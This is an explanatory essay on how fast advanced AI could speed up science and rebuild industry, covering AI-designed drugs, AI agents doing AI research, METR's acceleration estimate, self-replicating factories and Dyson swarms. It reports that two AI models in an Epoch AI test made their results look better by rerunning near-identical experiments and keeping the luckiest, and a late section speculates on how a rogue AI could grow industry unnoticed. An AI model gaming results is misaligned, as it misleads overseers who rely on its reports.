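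Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted such results in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* AI-discovered drugs had passed phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 80% to 90% of the time, well above the usual rate. About 40% passed phase 2, which tests whether a drug helps patients, much the same as for other drugs. The numbers are small, but they suggest that AI had got better at designing molecules than at understanding diseases. Better understanding would save the most time in phase 2, because so many drugs fail there.

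### AI doing AI research

Experiments in AI research mostly run on computers, so intelligence ought to matter more there than in fields where researchers must grow cells or recruit patients. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by giving AI agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. One was about the personalities language models can take on, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has changed. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. They rejected both of the agents' papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

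The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing computers, although nine of the eleven collaborators who had made a prediction expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But they chose their experiments badly. They began with ideas much like those in the original research, then dropped the most ambitious ones after small tests on data they had invented or picked by hand. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both agents left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

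Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had done the work. But another run, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way. The agents had time to run more and better tests, so they failed mainly because they reasoned poorly. Kelly's argument doesn't cover this case, and a model with better judgment might do much better even if experiments ran no faster.

Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes a test by Epoch AI with a more definite target. A recent paper had introduced a method for language models to learn from their own mistakes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper, 3,000 hours of computing each on specialised chips and asked them to invent a method as good. Sol's method achieved 35% of the paper's improvement, or 15% after allowing for the fact that it slowed training down. Fable 5's method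 did not help at all. Newer models that probably had seen the paper still didn't fully match it, so having the idea wasn't the only difficulty.

Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest. Fast and cheap testing makes this easy. If a drug company tests 20 useless drugs at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to work. Researchers who run many tests at once therefore have to repeat the successful ones, which takes up some of the time they saved.

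AI agents that can't do research alone can still speed up human researchers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

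The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis and falling to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Still, we would expect some acceleration if people choose the questions and agents do much of the engineering.

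### Where testing can't be skipped

Thinking can't replace a test when everything already known fits either result. In the 1980s doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with more of these beats were more likely to die. When American researchers compared two of the drugs with a placebo, patients on the drugs died more than twice as often, even though the drugs suppressed the irregular beats. A more intelligent doctor might have doubted the theory, but would still have needed the trial to find out how many people the drugs were killing.

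Needing a test delays a mind that can run it but doesn't stop it. A reaction in a dish may take a few hours, and a machine can shorten the total time by running thousands of reactions at once. For side effects that take years to appear, researchers can look for an early sign that predicts the result, but the heart drugs show the danger of trusting such a sign before checking it.

Many of the longest tests exist to protect people, so they slow down only those who care about protecting them. In his list, Amodei assumes an AI that accepts this constraint, and he says one that didn't would be dangerous. An AI that meant to harm people wouldn't need a 20-year safety trial. It would still need to know that its weapon worked, but that can take little testing. The scientists who built the first atomic bombs tested the plutonium design in the New Mexico desert in July 1945 because they weren't sure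 it would explode. The uranium design was simpler, so they tested its parts, calculated the rest, and didn't set off a complete bomb before the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

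## Self-replicating industry: how fast machines could rebuild the physical world

The Manhattan Project spent most of its money on plants to produce uranium and plutonium rather than on designing the atomic bomb, and it needed more than 100,000 people to build and run those plants. An AI that set out to rebuild the physical world would also need an industry, and the work could go no faster than that industry could grow. The boldest estimates assume that robots will build the factories that make more robots.

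### Deutsch's argument

The British physicist David Deutsch made the most general case against practical limits in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He argues that people can bring about any physical change that the laws of nature allow, provided they have the right knowledge. If nobody could ever achieve some change, whatever they knew, a regularity in nature would have to explain why. That regularity would itself be a law of nature, so the change would be one that the laws forbid.

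Deutsch also has an answer to the vacuum experiment. He argues that even the Earth keeps most people alive only because of what they know. A winter night in Oxfordshire, for example, would kill him if people had not learned to make clothes and heat houses. He then considers a cube of space between the galaxies, as wide as the solar system. It holds only about one atom per cubic metre, but that adds up to more than a billion tonnes of matter. He argues that people with enough knowledge could gather this matter, turn its hydrogen into heavier elements and build a space station.

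Even if Deutsch is right, his principle leaves out most of what someone worried about a powerful machine would want to know. It sets no time limit, so a project counts as achievable whether it takes ten weeks or ten million years. It also counts as achievable if the materials are on another planet. Nor does the principle account for opponents. The laws of nature allow a small country to conquer a large one, but the large country's army can usually prevent it. If one group can build a dam and another can stop it, both outcomes are achievable but only one will happen, and which one may depend on who acts first.

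### Why the doubling time matters most

A car factory can't make more workers, so its owners can't expand it faster than they can hire. In a *self-replicating* industry, machines would do all the work of building more machines, as well as the mines, power stations and chip factories they need. Such an industry would grow exponentially, doubling at roughly regular intervals until some resource ran short.

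People use about 2 × 10¹³ watts of power, and the Sun gives out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. To get from the first figure to the second, an industry would have to double about 44 times:

number of doublings = log₂(3.8 × 10²⁶ ÷ 2 × 10¹³) ≈ 44

| Doubling time | Time to grow a hundredfold | Time to match the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 3 months | 1.7 years |
| 1 year | 6.6 years | 44 years |
| 20 years | 133 years | Nearly 900 years |

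The industry's starting size matters much less. Starting with a thousandth as much adds only ten doublings, which take 20 weeks in the first row and ten years in the second. So if greater intelligence makes a large difference here, it will mainly be by shortening the doubling time.

In their 2025 paper *The Industrial Explosion*, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought described three stages of AI-driven industrial growth. At first, AI directs human workers, which might multiply physical output by ten within a few years. Robots then take over the physical work, and the industry copies itself about once a year. Finally, tiny machines that assemble things at the atomic scale might double in number in days or weeks. The third stage is the most speculative because nobody has built such machines, although bacteria show that very small things can copy themselves quickly.

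### A yearly doubling with today's factories

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a physicist at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, tests the idea of a yearly doubling against US government tables. The tables list what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and the buildings and equipment each one has. Binder uses them to work out how much steel, electricity and machinery it takes to make more steel, electricity and machinery. Binder assumes that AI can do all the work people do, and assumes no other new technology. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour around the clock would pay for itself in about six weeks, so robots add little to the cost of growth.

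Suppose that $100 worth of machines can produce $80 worth of new machines in a year, and that each new machine starts work at once. The industry then grows at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year, and

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ growth rate = 0.69 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.9 years

Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of its output and extra factories would have no one to work in them. The first part of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts with an economy whose plants run day and night, then adds complications one at a time. Each row below keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

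| What the calculation includes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computers | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.0 years |
| Average delays of one month for equipment and six for buildings | 1.2 years |
| Some output going to consumers | 2.2 years |

In an economy growing this fast, machinery would rise from about 1% of output today to 17%, and construction from about 5% to 20%.

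The calculation gives good reason to think that steel and concrete could multiply this quickly. It doesn't estimate when AI and robots will be able to replace every worker, and the household robots that Figure tested in 2026 still failed at nearly half their tasks. Binder accepts that economists who predict slow growth may be right, but says they are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. Introducing Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Vasco Grilo similarly objects that Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is.

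### Solar power that doubles in weeks

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers how fast the energy supply could grow with new technology. Binder uses the *energy payback time*, which is how long a power source takes to produce the energy used to make it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels can't keep growing by more than about 10% a day, even if nothing else limits growth.

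Present-day solar panels take about a year to pay back their energy, largely because manufacturers build them to last for decades. In an industry that doubles every few weeks, a panel that lasts one year is good enough. Binder's design is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, much like the sheeting farmers spread over soil, and robots would unroll it and staple it to the ground. Each square metre takes about 4.1 megajoules to make and delivers an average of 40 watts, so

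payback time = 4,100,000 joules ÷ 40 watts ≈ 100,000 seconds, or 28 hours

With batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the payback time rises to about ten days. Once Binder includes the energy and time needed to build the factories that make all this, the system can double in 16 days at best. Doubling times for other versions of the design, with allowances for slow transport, range from about ten days to a month.

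The design depends on some unproven parts. Nobody yet makes its light-absorbing layers on a large scale, and researchers have tested a catalyst in its batteries for only hundreds of hours, though it would have to last a year. More importantly, the calculation covers only energy. In Binder's model of an automated economy that uses present-day technology, making energy completely free would cut the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder thinks robots and computer chips could limit it even more, since they need long chains of specialised suppliers. The two-week row of the table therefore has some support for power supply, but not yet for industry as a whole.

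### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known plan for capturing the Sun's whole output comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*. They wanted to show how easily aliens could have reached us, which makes it more puzzling that we see none. Their plan needs a *Dyson swarm*, a cloud of mirrors and power stations in orbit around the Sun, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. To get enough metal, robots would take apart the planet Mercury. The plan assumes that

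- the robots start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury
- a third of the sunlight they collect becomes usable power
- a tenth of that power goes into throwing rock into space, at 9 megajoules per kilogram
- half of the rock is suitable for making mirrors and other collectors
- turning rock into collectors and putting them in orbit takes five years.

On these figures, the first square kilometre of panels would launch about 34 kilograms of rock a second. In five years, that would supply enough material for nearly 700 square kilometres of mirrors, which could then power more launches. If the area grew 700-fold every five years, it could surround the Sun after six rounds. In Armstrong and Sandberg's own simulation, the process takes 31 years, and most of the planet is taken apart in the last four.

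The 31 years begin once the robots are at work on Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to do whatever nature does, which is close to Deutsch's principle, and that machines can take over any task. But they expect self-replicating machines and the AI to run them at some point in "the next few millennia". They also mention a much slower design by the engineer Robert Freitas, who worked out in detail in 1980 how a space probe could build a copy of itself. He found it would take 500 years, mostly spent collecting fuel.

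Other plans are more modest. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) estimates that a swarm built from Mars could supply the Earth's power about fifty years after the first spacecraft left. It gives the late 2030s as a hoped-for start, and mentions a large spacecraft due to land on Mars in 2024, but that landing didn't happen. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) describes a factory that needs no people as far beyond present technology, so its plan has astronauts guide the machines.

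### Bulldozers

Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, thinks people who expect an explosion forget how construction starts. According to InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026), a Ukrainian report of a podcast interview that November, McGrew pointed out that even if an AI could design a Dyson sphere, someone would first need bulldozers to build a factory that makes bulldozers.

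McGrew also thinks AI research depends more on computer chips than on researchers. He estimates that AI companies make about 35% of the discoveries their chips would allow. Automating the research might raise that to 90%, but they could make that gain only once. Further gains would require more chips, and so more factories.

The world already has bulldozers, so this objection is about a slow start and doesn't rule out fast growth later. Binder's estimates allow for a slow start. If machines could do all human work tomorrow, Binder expects total production would still take several years to double, because there are few robots and not enough machine tools to make them. Electricity supply would double in about four years and then again in another two. McGrew also expects self-replicating factories, but later.

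Retooling factories is another cause of delay. A conventional automated production line can take half a year to build and becomes useless if the shape of a part changes, whereas a factory worker can learn a new job in a day. McGrew's new company, Arda, which automates factories, wants to make lines convertible in a week. Until someone manages this, a fast-growing industry that kept improving its products would also have to keep rebuilding its factories. More intelligence could help a lot, since McGrew thinks existing robot arms are precise enough for 90% of the work and mainly lack the software.

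### Scarce materials

Binder argues that even much poorer ores would hardly slow growth, because mining makes up only about 1% of economic output. Oil is the exception among raw materials, since building an economy four times as large would use up most of what is left. Switching to solar or nuclear power at today's costs would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

The solar film needs some rarer elements, including caesium and iodine. Known reserves of these two would run out before the power supply reached 100 trillion watts, about five times what people use now. Iodine is also available from seawater, and Binder thinks a design without caesium should be possible. He expects copper to run short only once panels cover most of the land, but his own figures suggest it would happen sooner. Covering all the land would take about 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, and he puts the world's known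 resources at 1.5 billion. Aluminium could replace some of the copper, as it already does in Binder's power lines.

Land is a firmer limit than any of these. Solar panels covering every continent would produce about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, which is about eight doublings above today's power use. At 16 days each, those doublings would take just over four months, and the other 36 would have to happen off land.

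### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. This heat now averages about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, too little to affect the global climate much. A hundred times as much would be 4 watts per square metre, roughly the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Starting from today's energy use, a nuclear-powered industry would reach that level in fewer than seven doublings. Solar panels on the ground add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway, though dark panels absorb more than pale desert.

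Heat would also be a problem for the plan to disassemble Mercury, even though moving industry into space is the usual answer to that problem. The blogger thequantummilkman, in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, calculates how hot the planet would get. A hot surface radiates power in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. If the Sun's whole output went into Mercury as heat, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. No known material stays solid much above 4,000 kelvin, and much of the planet's rock and metal melts at around 2,000.

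The robots would therefore have to work more slowly. If half the energy lifts rock and the other half becomes heat, dismantling the planet while keeping its surface below 2,000 kelvin would take about 850 years. With a limit of 4,000 kelvin, it would take about 53 years.

Heat rules out building the swarm quickly by the plan as written, but engineers might avoid this problem by using less of Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg divide half the planet's mass among their mirrors, making each equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick, though they say a thin film on a light frame would do. If the mirrors were a hundred times lighter, the robots would need to remove only the outer hundredth of the planet, which takes a sixtieth of the energy. At 2,000 kelvin, the 850 years would fall to about 14. thequantummilkman also suggests mining asteroids, which lose heat more easily because they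 are small and scattered.

### Law, rivals and resistance

People could also forbid self-replicating factories, or attack them. Binder expects regulation to slow such an industry but doubts it could stop one. If one country banned the robots, another would allow them and grow much richer, and the first would always be tempted to follow. Suppose two countries start with equal industries that could each grow at 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first will produce about twice as much as the second after two years.

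This is a good argument against relying on one country's ban, but Binder overstates how hard restraint is. New nuclear construction fell off in North America and much of Europe after the 1980s without a treaty forbidding it, because local opposition, safety rules and rising costs made it unattractive. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections to very fast growth and finds that most are unlikely to be decisive. But it treats the strength of regulation as an open question, and concludes that such growth is plausible but that we can't be confident it will happen.

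A rival could also bomb the mines, factories and fields of solar panels, which are too large to hide. The best time would be early, before the industry had outgrown everyone else's. If a country with a quarter of the world's industry doubled its output every year while the rest hardly grew, it would overtake all the others combined in under two years. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, considers whether a leading country could come to dominate the world in this way, and whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to build advanced AI but still win the industrial one.

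An AI acting against everyone's wishes would be in a weaker position than a country. It would have no land or army of its own, and it would have to get through the slow first years, when it still needed human suppliers, without anyone stopping it. An AI that people had put in charge of their factories would not have this problem.

### Estimating how hard things are to build

Many forecasts skip these details. Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, an essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, take as their example a prediction by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She expects that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop spacecraft that travel at close to the speed of light, or machines that build with single molecules, within a year or two. The prediction depends on how good the AI becomes and on how hard the technology is to develop. Researchers have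 studied the first question a good deal, but Denain and Ho say that almost nobody is working on the second. They propose a method with three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it exactly, such as a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onwards.
2. State what the AI is like, including how many copies there are, how fast they think and what machines they can control.
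3. Estimate how long that AI would take to develop the technology, or what resources it would need.

They know of only one public example, Binder's work on solar power. Economists have estimated how AI might affect total output, but nobody could tell from a hundredfold rise in output whether people had reached the stars. Fruit fly populations can double in days, but nobody knows whether factories could do anything similar. Armstrong and Sandberg worked through one project in detail, but didn't specify how capable the AI would be or how quickly it could do the engineering.

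A sceptic might say that nobody can predict technology this far ahead. Denain and Ho reply with the case of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who showed in 1903 that rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. His equation is

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass at the end)

Burning liquid hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres a second. A rocket must reach about 11.2 kilometres a second to escape the Earth's gravity, so ignoring air resistance and other losses, it must weigh 12 times as much at launch as it does once its fuel is spent. With gunpowder, whose exhaust moves at about 1 kilometre a second, it would have to weigh more than 70,000 times as much. Tsiolkovsky could therefore tell which kind of fuel to use before anyone had built the engine. Denain and Ho admit that they picked a forecast that succeeded and that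 many similar ones may have failed. The equation also couldn't be used to predict when such a rocket would be built, and calculations of this kind are generally better for working out whether something is possible than when it will happen.

The other obvious objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence. Denain and Ho suggest starting with something easier to imagine, a billion AIs each as good as the best human experts. If these could develop molecular machines within a few years, a billion smarter AIs could too. Smarter AIs might still succeed where the expert-level ones failed, but anyone who thought so would have to explain which step greater intelligence would shorten.
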